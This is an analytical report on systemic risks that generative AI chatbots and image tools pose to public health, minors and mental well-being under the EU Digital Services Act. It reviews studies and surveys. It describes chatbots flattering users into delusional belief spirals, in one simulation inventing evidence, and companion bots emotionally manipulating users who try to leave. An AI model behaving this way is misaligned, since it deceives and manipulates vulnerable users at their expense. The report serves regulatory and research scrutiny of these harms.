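# Systemic risks of generative AI services to public health, minors and mental well-being

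## The four kinds of harm and what makes a risk systemic

Generative AI services write text or make images on request. People use them for homework and office work, and for medical questions, company and advice in a crisis, and some of these uses cause harm. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation on online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines, treats such harms as a problem for society as a whole. It puts extra duties on very large online platforms and search engines, which are services that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as very large. Their providers must look for "systemic risks" at least once a year and reduce the ones they find. The Commission designated OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027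 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

### The wording of the law

Article 34(1) of the DSA sorts systemic risks into four groups. Points (a) to (c) deal with illegal content, with fundamental rights, and with elections, public debate and public security. Point (d) is the one that matters here. In the text that the Council of the European Union (2022) published, it covers "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" that bear on gender-based violence, on public health or on the protection of minors. It also covers harm to someone's body or mind, provided the consequences are "serious". (Article 34(2)(d) is a different provision, about advertising systems.)

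Because the effects need only be foreseeable, a provider cannot wait until someone is harmed to start its assessment. The word "serious" qualifies only the last item. On a plain reading, the assessment must therefore cover any negative effect on the protection of minors, but an adult's passing bad mood is not serious enough to include.

Recital 83, a passage in the preamble that explains the article but adds no duties, attributes these risks to the design, functioning or use of a service, including its manipulation. Its two examples are coordinated disinformation campaigns about public health and interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addictions. Both come from social media, which is unsurprising because the legislators finished the text shortly before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Recital 84 adds that providers should consider information that is legal but contributes to the risk.

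### What each harm covers

The DSA does not define any of the four harms, so their meaning has to come from related laws and from the European Board for Digital Services (2026). The Board brings together the national regulators and publishes a yearly report on systemic risks.

The nearest definition of gender-based violence is in the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women and domestic violence (Council of the European Union, 2024). The directive defines violence against women as acts of gender-based violence that target a woman or girl because she is one, or that affect women and girls disproportionately, and that cause or are likely to cause physical, sexual, psychological or economic harm. The Board uses the term more widely and includes harassment of LGBTQ+ people. The obvious generative AI example is a "nudification" tool, which turns a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic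 nude. Article 5 of the directive obliges member states to criminalise making sexually explicit fakes, but only if the maker then makes them public without consent and serious harm is likely. Someone who makes such a picture, shows it to nobody and threatens nobody commits no offence under that article. The tool can still be a risk under the DSA, because the assessment is not limited to illegal content.

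Public health risks affect whole populations. The European Board for Digital Services includes false or misleading health information in this category, along with the spread of harmful products such as counterfeit blood pressure monitors. A search assistant that gave the same wrong advice about a vaccine to everyone who asked would be an example of health misinformation. If it misled only one person, the harm would be to individual well-being, but misleading tens of thousands of people in the same way can change the vaccination rate.

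Harm to minors is defined by the victim's age rather than by the type of harm. The 2024 directive defines a child as anyone under 18. The Board's list includes compulsive use, content that is lawful for adults but harmful to children, access to adult services, grooming, and sexual exploitation. An AI example would be a companion chatbot that engages in sexual role-play with a thirteen-year-old who entered a false birth year.

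The fourth harm is to physical and mental well-being, which includes self-harm, suicide and eating disorders as well as compulsive use, anxiety and trauma. For example, a chatbot might agree, over weeks of conversation, with a user's growing conviction that the neighbours are spying on him. The Board's report offers little on cases like this. It lists AI systems among the risk factors for the other three harms, but for well-being it names only interface design, monetisation and recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. This is probably because the Board drew on risk assessments from 23 platforms and 2 search engines, none of which was a stand-alone chatbot. Regulators were already considering chatbots by then. MLex's *Co-ordinated action needed on AI chatbot risks, EU digital regulators say* (2026) reports a call from the Board in February of that year, though it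 mainly concerned illegal sexual images.

The four harms overlap a good deal. Suppose a fifteen-year-old boy uploads a holiday photo of a girl in his class to an image tool, gets back a nude and posts it in the class group chat. This is gender-based violence and it harms a minor, and the girl's fear and humiliation may well be serious enough to count as harm to well-being too. Only public health is largely unaffected. The case probably also falls under point (a), illegal content. Rigotti et al. (2025) point out in *Overlapping offences, divergent logics* that Article 5 of the 2024 directive extends to girls and so potentially overlaps with the EU's older law on child sexual abuse. If somebody then demands money to stop the picture spreading, that is also extortion, a danger that Save the Children Denmark raised with the Board.

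The choice of heading affects which safeguards a provider considers. A provider that files the episode under "minors" will think first of checking users' ages. An age check might have stopped the boy, but it would not have protected the girl if the uploader had been an adult, because she never used the tool.

### Reach, design and repetition

The DSA does not define "systemic" either. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the term to finance, where it means the breakdown of a whole system rather than of one part, as when one bank's failure causes others to fail. The paper draws four features of systemic risk from the wider literature: large scale, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and complexity that lets failures cascade.

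A large enough number of unconnected harms can be systemic under the DSA. Recital 79 says that providers should consider the severity and probability of the harm, and suggests that they assess how many people it could affect, whether it is irreversible and how hard it would be to restore the situation before it. The financial definition would exclude even ten thousand separate crises that a chatbot handled badly, because none of them causes another.

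In practice, a service's reach and design help determine whether a risk is systemic. The legislators judged that a service's risks may have a disproportionate impact when it has 45 million users, a tenth of the EU's population. Article 34(1) covers risks that stem from the design or functioning of a service and its related systems, or from how people use it. This ties the harm to things a provider can change, such as a default setting or the way it trains its model.

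Repetition matters more for AI than for most products. A human counsellor with a bad habit harms that counsellor's own clients, whereas a model with the same habit can carry it into every similar conversation in every country until the provider changes the model. Hacker and colleagues call this a single-model risk: when very many people and organisations depend on one model, its errors arrive everywhere together. (So do its repairs, which is the encouraging side of the same fact.)

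The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently from the DSA. In the AI Act, it refers to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has such capabilities. Hacker and colleagues object that far less advanced image models already do severe damage through nudification. From here on, "systemic risk" has the DSA's meaning, which does not depend on a model's sophistication.

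### A rare harm and a large audience

Reach matters because even a small share of a very large user base is many people. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare, which is true as a share of traffic, but ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, a figure Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) attributes to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. At that size, the two groups come to 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, the same totals as in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

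For a service with 45 million users, 0.15% is 67,500 people. This is only a rough guide, because the DSA counts monthly users in the EU, while OpenAI's percentages are of weekly users worldwide.

These are counts of people in apparent distress and do not measure harm. The number of people a chatbot harms is N × p × q, where N is the number of users, p the share at risk and q the share of those at risk whom the chatbot's replies leave worse off. If q were 1%, the chatbot would harm 12,000 of the 1.2 million people each week. Nobody outside OpenAI can say what q is, and OpenAI may not know either. OpenAI's own tests do not measure it. In those tests, the updated model's replies complied with the desired behaviour in 91% of hard self-harm conversations, but OpenAI chose those conversations because the model was likely to fail in them, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary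 traffic. A reply can also break the company's guidelines without hurting anyone.

Even p is less certain than it looks, because detectors of rare events raise many false alarms. If 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) express suicidal intent, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest will flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. More than four in ten flags are then wrong, and the uncorrected rate is 0.23%. OpenAI makes the same general point, using the example of a medical test for a rare disease, and describes its percentages as initial estimates. They are good enough to establish the order of magnitude, which is sufficient for the argument about reach.

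### Four kinds of product

The harms also depend on the type of service. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude handle many tasks, so a conversation that begins with a tax form may turn to the user's divorce. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are designed for friendship, romance or role-play. They sell attachment, so it is hard to treat attachment as a side effect. Image generators turn a description or an uploaded photo into a picture, and the person harmed is often not a user.

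Platforms with built-in assistants combine a generative AI tool with a ready audience. Hacker and colleagues mention the generative answers in Microsoft's search engine Bing, AI help with posts on LinkedIn, and Grok on the social network X. They treat Grok's sexualised images of real people as a nearly perfect example of a model and a platform making each other worse. People can also come across such tools without looking for them. Save the Children Denmark told the European Board for Digital Services that platforms children use now include AI functions by default.

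These types overlap. ChatGPT also makes images, and many people use a general-purpose chatbot as a companion. A provider that assessed only the intended uses of its service would miss much of the risk, and Article 34 expressly covers how people actually use a service.

### A feed and a private reply

Most experience with DSA risk assessment comes from social media, which centres on the feed. Someone writes a post, a recommender system ranks it, and thousands or millions of people see the same post. The harm comes largely from this spread. Because the post exists in one fixed form, outsiders can find it, count its views and report it. For the same reason, a platform can catch further copies of known illegal images with "hash matching", which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with those of the known images.

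A chatbot writes each reply on request, for one person, based on what that person has already written, and normally nobody else reads it. There is therefore no third-party author to suspend and no bystander to report the reply. There is also no fixed text to match, because a million users may get differently worded replies that all show the same tendency. OpenAI describes signals of risk as subtle, spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversation, so a moderator who judges one message at a time, as with posts, can miss the pattern.

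*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) describes a similar shift in search, from lists of links to a single synthesised answer. It cites research in which Google users who saw an AI summary were almost half as likely to click through to another website. Someone who reads only the summary has fewer chances to notice that a second source disagrees.

Point (d) of Article 34(1) of the DSA fits a private reply better than point (a) does. Point (a) is about the "dissemination" of illegal content, an awkward word for a message with one reader. Point (d) covers any negative effect of the listed kinds, whether or not content is disseminated. The factors that providers must examine under Article 34(2) lean towards feeds: recommender systems, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and data practices. But the first factor also includes "any other relevant algorithmic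 system", which easily covers a language model.

### Kinds of evidence

Harm is also hard to study because these conversations are private. Researchers have studied it in several ways, and much of the public argument about chatbots comes from using one kind of evidence to answer a question that requires another.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How many people? | Surveys, and companies' counts from their own traffic | Whether the chatbot caused the distress, or distressed people came to the chatbot |
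| What causes what? | Randomised trials, which assign people by lot to different kinds or amounts of chatbot use | Rare, severe or slow harms |
| What does a model do? | Tests in which researchers, or another model, play the user and grade the replies | How often real users meet the same behaviour, and what it does to them |
| What happened to a person? | Chat logs, patient records and court files | How common such cases are, and what would have happened without the chatbot |

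The gap in the second row is the most awkward one for a regulator. Trials provide the best evidence about causes, but at OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a trial with 1,000 ordinary users would include only one or two people with explicit suicidal indicators in a given week. It could detect a modest average change in loneliness and still show almost nothing about suicide. For the gravest harms, regulators are left with tests and individual cases, and neither can show how common those harms are.

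## How a conversation could do harm

Researchers have proposed several ways that talking to a chatbot might harm someone. The chatbot might strengthen a false belief, encourage a bond that the user struggles to give up, or take up time the user would have spent with other people. Commercial pressure may make each of these more likely, and children may be more easily affected. These are all hypotheses, some better tested than others, but they lead to different predictions, so researchers can use evidence to distinguish between them.

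Any claim of harm needs a comparison. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) compares the user's situation with a world without the companion and with a world where the companion is designed more responsibly. On this view, a companion that acts jealous and discourages its user from seeing friends does harm if a better design would not have isolated the user. The second comparison is more useful to a provider because a provider can change its chatbot but is unlikely to withdraw it.

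### Belief feedback

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe a loop. A user voices a suspicion, for instance that her team left her out of lunch on purpose. A sycophantic model, meaning one that tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, affirms it. She takes the reply as an outside opinion, grows more confident and states the suspicion more firmly in her next message. The model then writes its next reply from the whole conversation, which now contains her firmer claim and its own agreement. (*Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.)

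How much her confidence grows depends on how much she reads into each affirmation. Suppose she starts with a 5% belief in her suspicion, or odds of 1 to 19, and assumes each time that the model is three times as likely to agree if the suspicion is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, each affirmation then triples the odds. After five affirmations, the odds are 3⁵/19 = 243/19, or about 12.8 to 1, which is a probability of 93%.

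| Affirmations so far | Belief if each counts as 3 to 1 | Belief if each counts as 1.5 to 1 | Belief if each counts as 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| 2 | 32% | 11% | 5% |
| 3 | 59% | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 81% | 21% | 5% |
| 5 | 93% | 29% | 5% |

If the model affirms everything, the correct ratio is 1 to 1. It would have agreed whether or not her colleagues were avoiding her, so its agreement carries no information, and she should still put the probability at 5% however many times it agrees. A model that agrees with 90% of true suspicions and 60% of false ones would have a ratio of 1.5 to 1. If later replies only repeat the first, they add no information, so even an adviser with a ratio of 3 to 1 should raise her estimate to no more than 14%.

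This can happen even if she is not gullible and does not want the suspicion to be true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a user who reasons perfectly except that she thinks the chatbot draws its examples from the world, when it actually picks examples that fit her hypothesis. They find that the average belief across many such users does not change, yet each user grows more certain. If a hundred users start out 5% confident in the suspicion, and each voices it with a probability equal to her belief in it, about five should end up convinced and the other ninety-five should end up sure of the opposite. But a worried person probably raises the worry much more often than one time in twenty, so the table is the better guide for her.

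Batista and Griffiths also ran an experiment in which 557 adults tried to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Participants stated a guess in each of three rounds, and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them a new example between rounds. With the chatbot's default behaviour, 5.9% of people found the rule and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the examples were random even numbers, chosen regardless of the guess, 29.5% found it and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. The default chatbot gave too few examples that would have shown people they were wrong. The experiment was a five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake, so it supports the mechanism but does not show that the mechanism produces delusions.

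*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated longer conversations. The simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion, the chatbot reports one piece of evidence, and she updates her belief. With probability π, the chatbot reports whatever best supports what she just said, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise, it reports a true item at random. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each value of π and counted the users who became 99% sure of the false claim at some point. Almost none did at π = 0. The rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached one half at π = 1, where the replies contained no information about the world.

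Two remedies lowered the rate in the simulation. The first stopped the chatbot from inventing evidence, though it could still mislead users by selecting which true facts to present. The second warned users about sycophancy. A warned user soon notices when a chatbot nearly always agrees, discounts what it says and stays undecided. Partial sycophancy is harder to detect, so the risk to warned users was clearly raised for π between 0.1 and 0.5 and declined from about 0.6. If real people behave similarly, reducing a model's sycophancy from very high to moderate could increase the risk to users who know about sycophancy. But the simulated user hears only from the chatbot, and most real users have other sources.

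Memory could carry the loop from one conversation to the next. Many chatbots keep a profile of the user, and *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for answers that favour the user's stored beliefs when the question calls for a neutral reply. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chats from each of 38 US students, then tested how models handled requests for personal advice with and without this background. A memory profile increased over-agreeable answers by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. Newer models have since replaced all three. The variation suggests that memory does not have to reinforce the loop, and that companies have some control over whether it does.

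Evidence about the complete loop is more limited. Dohnány and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play both the user and the chatbot in 300 short conversations, and found that paranoia in either party's message predicted paranoia in the other's reply. However, they had instructed the chatbot to adopt particular personas, some of which reinforced paranoia, and a language model playing a user may not respond as a person would.

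*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the real chat logs of 19 people who had delusional episodes while using chatbots. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs much better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. Added up over time, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) also found that sycophancy was common in the logs it analysed, but sycophancy does not fully explain the influence of the chatbot's earlier messages. A chatbot that has endorsed a delusion may keep endorsing it simply because its replies tend to stay consistent with its earlier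 ones.

If belief feedback is real, a chatbot should endorse false beliefs more as a conversation lengthens, and less when the user starts a new one with memory switched off. Models that disagree more readily should strengthen users' beliefs less often. The effect should be largest in people who revise their beliefs heavily on little evidence. Dohnány and colleagues expect this of people with psychosis, who are prone to jump to conclusions.

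### Attachment, and wanting without liking

A chatbot might also harm someone who believes nothing false. Attachment theory, which began as an account of infants and their carers, holds that distress drives people to seek out a protective figure. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that people's relationships with companion chatbots show the theory's four markers: users keep the companion close, grieve when an update changes it, turn to it for comfort and draw confidence from it in other parts of their lives. De Freitas concedes that the evidence is weakest for the last of these, known as the "secure base". This gap is important because a secure base would distinguish a bond that helps someone from one that is merely hard to leave.

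People may become unusually attached to companion chatbots because the chatbots combine several features: they reply at any hour, seem to understand and rarely judge. A celebrity also seems to have an inner life but does not answer fans' messages, while a friend answers but is sometimes unavailable or unimpressed.

De Freitas adds that people also have a drive to look after anyone who seems distressed, and that a chatbot can trigger it by acting hurt when the user says goodbye. Leaving then means abandoning an apparent friend in need as well as giving up a source of comfort. If this is right, guilt appeals should hold users longest when they are already attached, and users who feel responsible for the chatbot should withdraw most from other people. De Freitas leaves both predictions for future experiments to test.

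*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studies "relationship-seeking" behaviour, by which an AI invites users to bond with it. This behaviour includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. The paper also examines whether repeated exposure separates "liking" an experience from "wanting" more of it.

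That distinction comes from research on addiction. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain brain regions. The rats never sought food voluntarily, but they still made the normal facial expressions of pleasure when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. So the brain can separate wanting a reward from enjoying it. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use amplifies the wanting in vulnerable people, so craving can grow while enjoyment stays flat or falls.

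Applied to chatbots, the theory predicts that users will enjoy conversations less over time but find them harder to give up. Kirk and colleagues found signs of this pattern in a four-week trial, but the analogy with drugs is loose. Their main measure of attachment was how sad people felt when conversations ended, which is very different from a craving that survives months of abstinence. This sadness also increased mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues think their results may be better described as the crowding out of healthier activities than as addiction.

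Many good friendships also become less exciting and harder to lose, so fondness for a chatbot is poor evidence of emotional dependence. Emotional dependence is a continued need for the chatbot's company or approval that causes distress or crowds out other parts of life, and a researcher has to show at least one of those effects to establish it. Kirk and colleagues suggest also checking whether users feel better understood as the bond deepens, as they would with a friend, or less understood.

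### Displacement or compensation

According to the displacement hypothesis, talking to a chatbot takes time and attention away from people, who offer things a chatbot may not, such as mutual investment and shared experience (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). This could happen even when the user is not looking for company. Someone who asks a chatbot about a spreadsheet may be skipping a chat with a colleague, but AI could also help finish the spreadsheet sooner and free an hour for friends (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*).

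The rival view, compensation, is that lonely people turn to chatbots because they lack company, and benefit from doing so. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) cites studies in which relief from isolation was greatest among people with small social networks or social anxiety. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), also drawing on earlier work, reports that companions can ease loneliness in the moment but that heavy, dependent use can worsen it, particularly for people with little human support. People with few social ties may therefore benefit most from chatbots and also be most at risk from heavy use.

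Displacement and compensation both predict that heavy users will be lonelier, so a survey showing this cannot tell us which hypothesis is right. If people stop using the chatbot, displacement implies that they will see more of other people and feel less lonely, whereas compensation implies that isolated users will feel worse. Zhao and colleagues' randomised trial of two weeks without AI assistants supports displacement, but its participants used AI mostly for practical tasks, so it is weak evidence about people who use it for company. Zhang and colleagues' year-long study of Character.AI users is also consistent with displacement. However, it measured later chatbot use and face-to-face contact in the same survey, so having less contact may have led people to use the chatbot more.

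*The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots that a chatbot can both help and harm, because it intensifies whatever emotional state the user brings to it. If so, a trial could report an average effect of zero while some participants improved and others got worse. But almost any outcome can look like amplification afterwards. A fair test would record people's emotional state first and then check whether it predicts who improves and who gets worse.

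### What training and business models reward

Companies tune chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate replies and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly. People tend to like agreement, and Dohnány and colleagues call the result a proxy failure. Ratings stand in for what is good for the user, and a model that gets very good at earning high ratings can stray from that goal. The timing of ratings makes this worse, because raters typically judge single exchanges, which Kirk and colleagues note is when relationship-seeking behaviour is most appealing. In their trial, much of that appeal had worn off within a month.

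A company that sincerely wants satisfied users can unintentionally train its chatbot to flatter them by asking them the wrong question. Users may then reward the flattery again through their choice of chatbot. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments in which people rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

Engagement is a more deliberate motive, because a company that earns more when people stay longer on its app has a reason to make leaving difficult. Knox and colleagues map possible paths from commercial incentives to traits such as relationships with no natural end, and mention that the developers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot, explicitly optimised it for engagement. They stress that most of the links in their map are speculative. De Freitas has firmer evidence from an audit of five major companion platforms, which found emotionally manipulative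 replies to goodbyes on all of them. The audit does not establish the motive, however, since a model might have learned clingy farewells from fiction in its training data.

Training chatbots on people's approval should make both general-purpose and companion chatbots sycophantic, whatever the provider's business model. The problem should shrink if raters judge conversations by how they feel weeks later. If the pursuit of engagement leads chatbots to manipulate users who say goodbye, this should be most common where income depends on time spent. A flat subscription weakens that link because each extra message adds to the provider's computing costs, though an attached customer is also less likely to cancel.

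These pressures can reinforce one another. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which training models to sound more empathetic also made them more likely to validate users' false beliefs. A company that tries to make its chatbot kinder could therefore strengthen the belief loop.

### Why minors may be more susceptible

The developmental argument is that adolescents respond strongly to social cues before their self-control has matured. De Freitas applies this to chatbots in a single line, suggesting that a chatbot's plea not to leave may work especially well on adolescents. Chandra and colleagues mention a parallel from friendship research, co-rumination, in which two adolescents keep validating each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed. A sycophantic chatbot could fill the friend's role and would keep validating those thoughts after a friend had lost interest.

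A thirteen-year-old may also be more vulnerable than an adult because they have less experience to check a confident answer against. Losing an evening to a chatbot may do more harm at an age when people are still learning how friendships work.

There is only weak evidence that these differences change how a chatbot affects young users. Kirk and colleagues tested adults, the youngest participant in Batista and Griffiths's experiment was 18, and Jain and colleagues studied university students. Kirk and colleagues found that companionship use was concentrated among younger adults, but this doesn't show that younger adults are more easily harmed by it. Susceptibility may not fall steadily with age either, since De Freitas also worries about elderly people who have lost family or pets and have nobody left to look after. A proper test would give teenagers and adults the same chatbot and compare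 the effects, which is ethically difficult if the expected effect is harm.

### The sceptics' case

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that television and radio shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. A man who would once have heard messages in a news broadcast may now find them in ChatGPT. An affirming reply also doesn't prove that the chatbot did harm, because contradicting a delusion often fails too, and a chatbot that challenged his beliefs might have left him just as ill.

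Among hundreds of millions of users, some will develop psychosis soon after using a chatbot by coincidence. Suppose, for illustration, that two people in every 10,000 develop psychosis in a given year. Among 800 million users that is 160,000 people, many of whom would have used a chatbot in the preceding weeks even if chatbots were harmless. Mental illness can also increase chatbot use. Someone becoming manic sleeps little and talks a great deal, and a chatbot is available at three in the morning when other people are asleep. Isolation and distress could likewise explain why heavy users of companion chatbots report lower well-being.

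These objections are strong against arguments that only count cases, but weaker against the feedback mechanism, because a chatbot replies to the user's particular suspicion and a television never did. In Mehta and colleagues' logs, the chatbot's earlier messages helped predict the user's next one even after accounting for what the user had already written. Feedback would produce this pattern, but a worsening illness could produce some of it too. The sample also came largely from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them.

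A chatbot could also prolong or deepen an episode that it did not start. By Knox and colleagues' definition, this would still be harm if a better-designed chatbot would have let the episode fade. Researchers cannot ethically try to induce delusions to test whether chatbots contribute to them, but companies often change their models, and those changes could provide evidence. If a provider makes its chatbot markedly less sycophantic, users should become unwell less often, for less time, or both if belief feedback matters, and about as often and for as long as before if the sceptics are right.

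## How many people turn to chatbots for support, and how many are in distress

The sceptics' argument from coincidence depends on how many people talk to chatbots about their troubles and how many of those people are unwell. On the first question, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found reports that between 3% and 70% of AI users use it for their mental health. They approximate the figure at 27% and attribute the range to mixed data sources and a lack of agreed definitions. Differences in whom the researchers asked, when, and in what words explain much of the range.

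### Young people in the United States and England

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, *JAMA Pediatrics*, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. The respondents came from a panel that the research organisation RAND recruits from randomly chosen addresses. The researchers asked those who had ever used a chatbot whether they had sought mental health advice from one when feeling "sad, angry, nervous, or stressed". Of all respondents, 19.2% had, which corresponds to about 8.2 million Americans in this age group. The share was 25.0% among females and 24.1% among those aged 18 to 21.

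Most of these users (63.3%) had told nobody about it, while 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor.

Among young people who had ever asked a chatbot for support, 42.8% did so at least once a month and 5.8% did so daily or almost daily. These groups make up about 8% and 1% of all young people, respectively. The percentages of users are based on roughly 190 people, and about four in ten of those invited to the survey did not complete it.

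Much the same team had run a similar survey in February and March 2025. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) put the share at 13.1% of 1,058 respondents. (The later paper dates this survey to 2024, but the fieldwork was only about eight months before the November survey.) The share rose by almost half between the two surveys, but regular use may not have risen at all. In the earlier survey, 65.5% of users sought advice at least monthly. That is 8.6% of all respondents, compared with 8.2% in November. The growth seems to have been in occasional use, and some of it may come from the wording, because the earlier question did not mention stress.

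The figure for England is far lower. In *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 24,132 students to the OxWell school survey. Of these students, 662 (2.7%) had used AI platforms such as ChatGPT for mental health support in the past year. Of the users who rated that support, 55.9% found it helpful and 12.8% unhelpful. Nearly two-thirds of users (63.2%) would have liked more mental health support, not necessarily from AI. Most of the 662 users (92.1%) had also had support from elsewhere, and the other 52 had used only AI.

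Age and timing explain much of the gap between 19.2% and 2.7%. The American sample included people up to age 21, while the English students had a mean age of 14.0. The English students also answered between February and May 2025, about when the earlier American survey took place. The American papers give enough detail to recalculate the results without the 18-to-21-year-olds.

| Group | Date | Used AI for mental health advice or support |
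|---|---|---|
| US, ages 12 to 21 | November 2025 | 19.2% |
| US, ages 12 to 17 (calculated) | November 2025 | about 16% |
| US, ages 12 to 17 (calculated) | February to March 2025 | about 8% |
| England, mostly ages 11 to 18 | February to May 2025 | 2.7% |

The calculation also suggests that use doubled within the year among American minors but rose only slightly among 18-to-21-year-olds, from 22.2% to 24.1%. These subgroups are small, so the doubling is only a rough estimate.

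The last two rows still differ threefold, probably mostly because the questions were different. The American researchers asked whether people used chatbots when upset. The OxWell questionnaire listed AI as one of several sources of mental health support, from websites to specialist services. Okechukwu and colleagues think this may have made their estimate more conservative. A girl who had asked ChatGPT how to make up with her best friend could easily have said yes in the American survey and no in the English one. The American question also covered any past use and the English one only a single year, but that should matter less because the technology is so new.

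OxWell's sample is much larger than the American one, but it is not random. Schools, mostly around Oxfordshire and Liverpool, opted in, and a quarter of the students who agreed to take part never reached the question about AI. The American sample is small but closer to random, so it is the better guide to how common such use is. The English sample is more useful for comparing users with non-users, since it has several times as many of both.

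The helpfulness ratings also appear to conflict, partly because the surveys offered different answer options. Among the American users, 91.7% called the advice helpful, but two-thirds of them chose "somewhat helpful", and the only option below that was "not helpful". English students could also answer "neither helpful nor unhelpful", and 31.4% did.

### Adults

Before their trial of relationship-seeking AI, Kirk and colleagues surveyed its 2,028 participants, selected to match the UK census. In the previous twelve months, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users (68%) had turned to general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and only 5% to AI designed for companionship, so a regulator who looked only at companion chatbots would miss most of this use. However, the participants had signed up to talk to an AI every weekday for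 a month, and may have been keener on the technology than other people their age.

Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 UK adults online in December 2025. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% used them for personal and emotional support, such as talking through relationship problems or getting help with important decisions. Weekly users made up about 68% of the sample, so these people were about 21% of all respondents. The share of all UK adults is probably lower, because Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and 93% of their respondents had used a chatbot. In a 2026 Ipsos survey they cite, 58% had used one and 35% did so weekly. If 31% of those weekly users sought support, that would be about 11% of adults.

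The same survey found that 20.2% of respondents had tried an AI companion, although almost a third of these had done so only once or twice. Kirk and colleagues' 5% is a share of people who had sought companionship or support from AI, so the two numbers conflict less than they seem to.

Results also differ between polls that specifically mention mental health. The Irish Times' *‘It’s just there on your phone’* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 people by the charity Mental Health UK and the polling company Censuswide, in which 37% of UK adults had tried chatbots for conversations about mental health or wellbeing. The share was 64% among people aged 25 to 34 and 15% among those aged 55 and over. In the United States, 16% of adults had turned to AI for their mental health in the past year, according to a poll by the health research group KFF described in WBUR's *Many people now trust AI with their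 feelings*. "Wellbeing" is a broad term, and the UK figure includes people who tried a chatbot once and stopped.

Convenience samples can produce higher figures. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that 40.4% of the first-year applied psychology students in its sample had used chatbots for mental health purposes. This figure is a poor guide to use among the public, but the study also covers disclosure to therapists, which the national surveys do not. Of the 42 users who were or had been in psychological treatment, 35 had not told their therapist about the chatbot, so clinicians who want to know will generally have to ask.

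### What the companies count

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Companies can examine the conversations directly, but they see only what users type, and they choose how to define seeking support and being in distress.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of sensitive conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and estimated how much of ChatGPT's real traffic matched each description. Its October 2025 estimates cover suicide, psychosis and emotional reliance, and give each rate as a share of users and as a share of messages.

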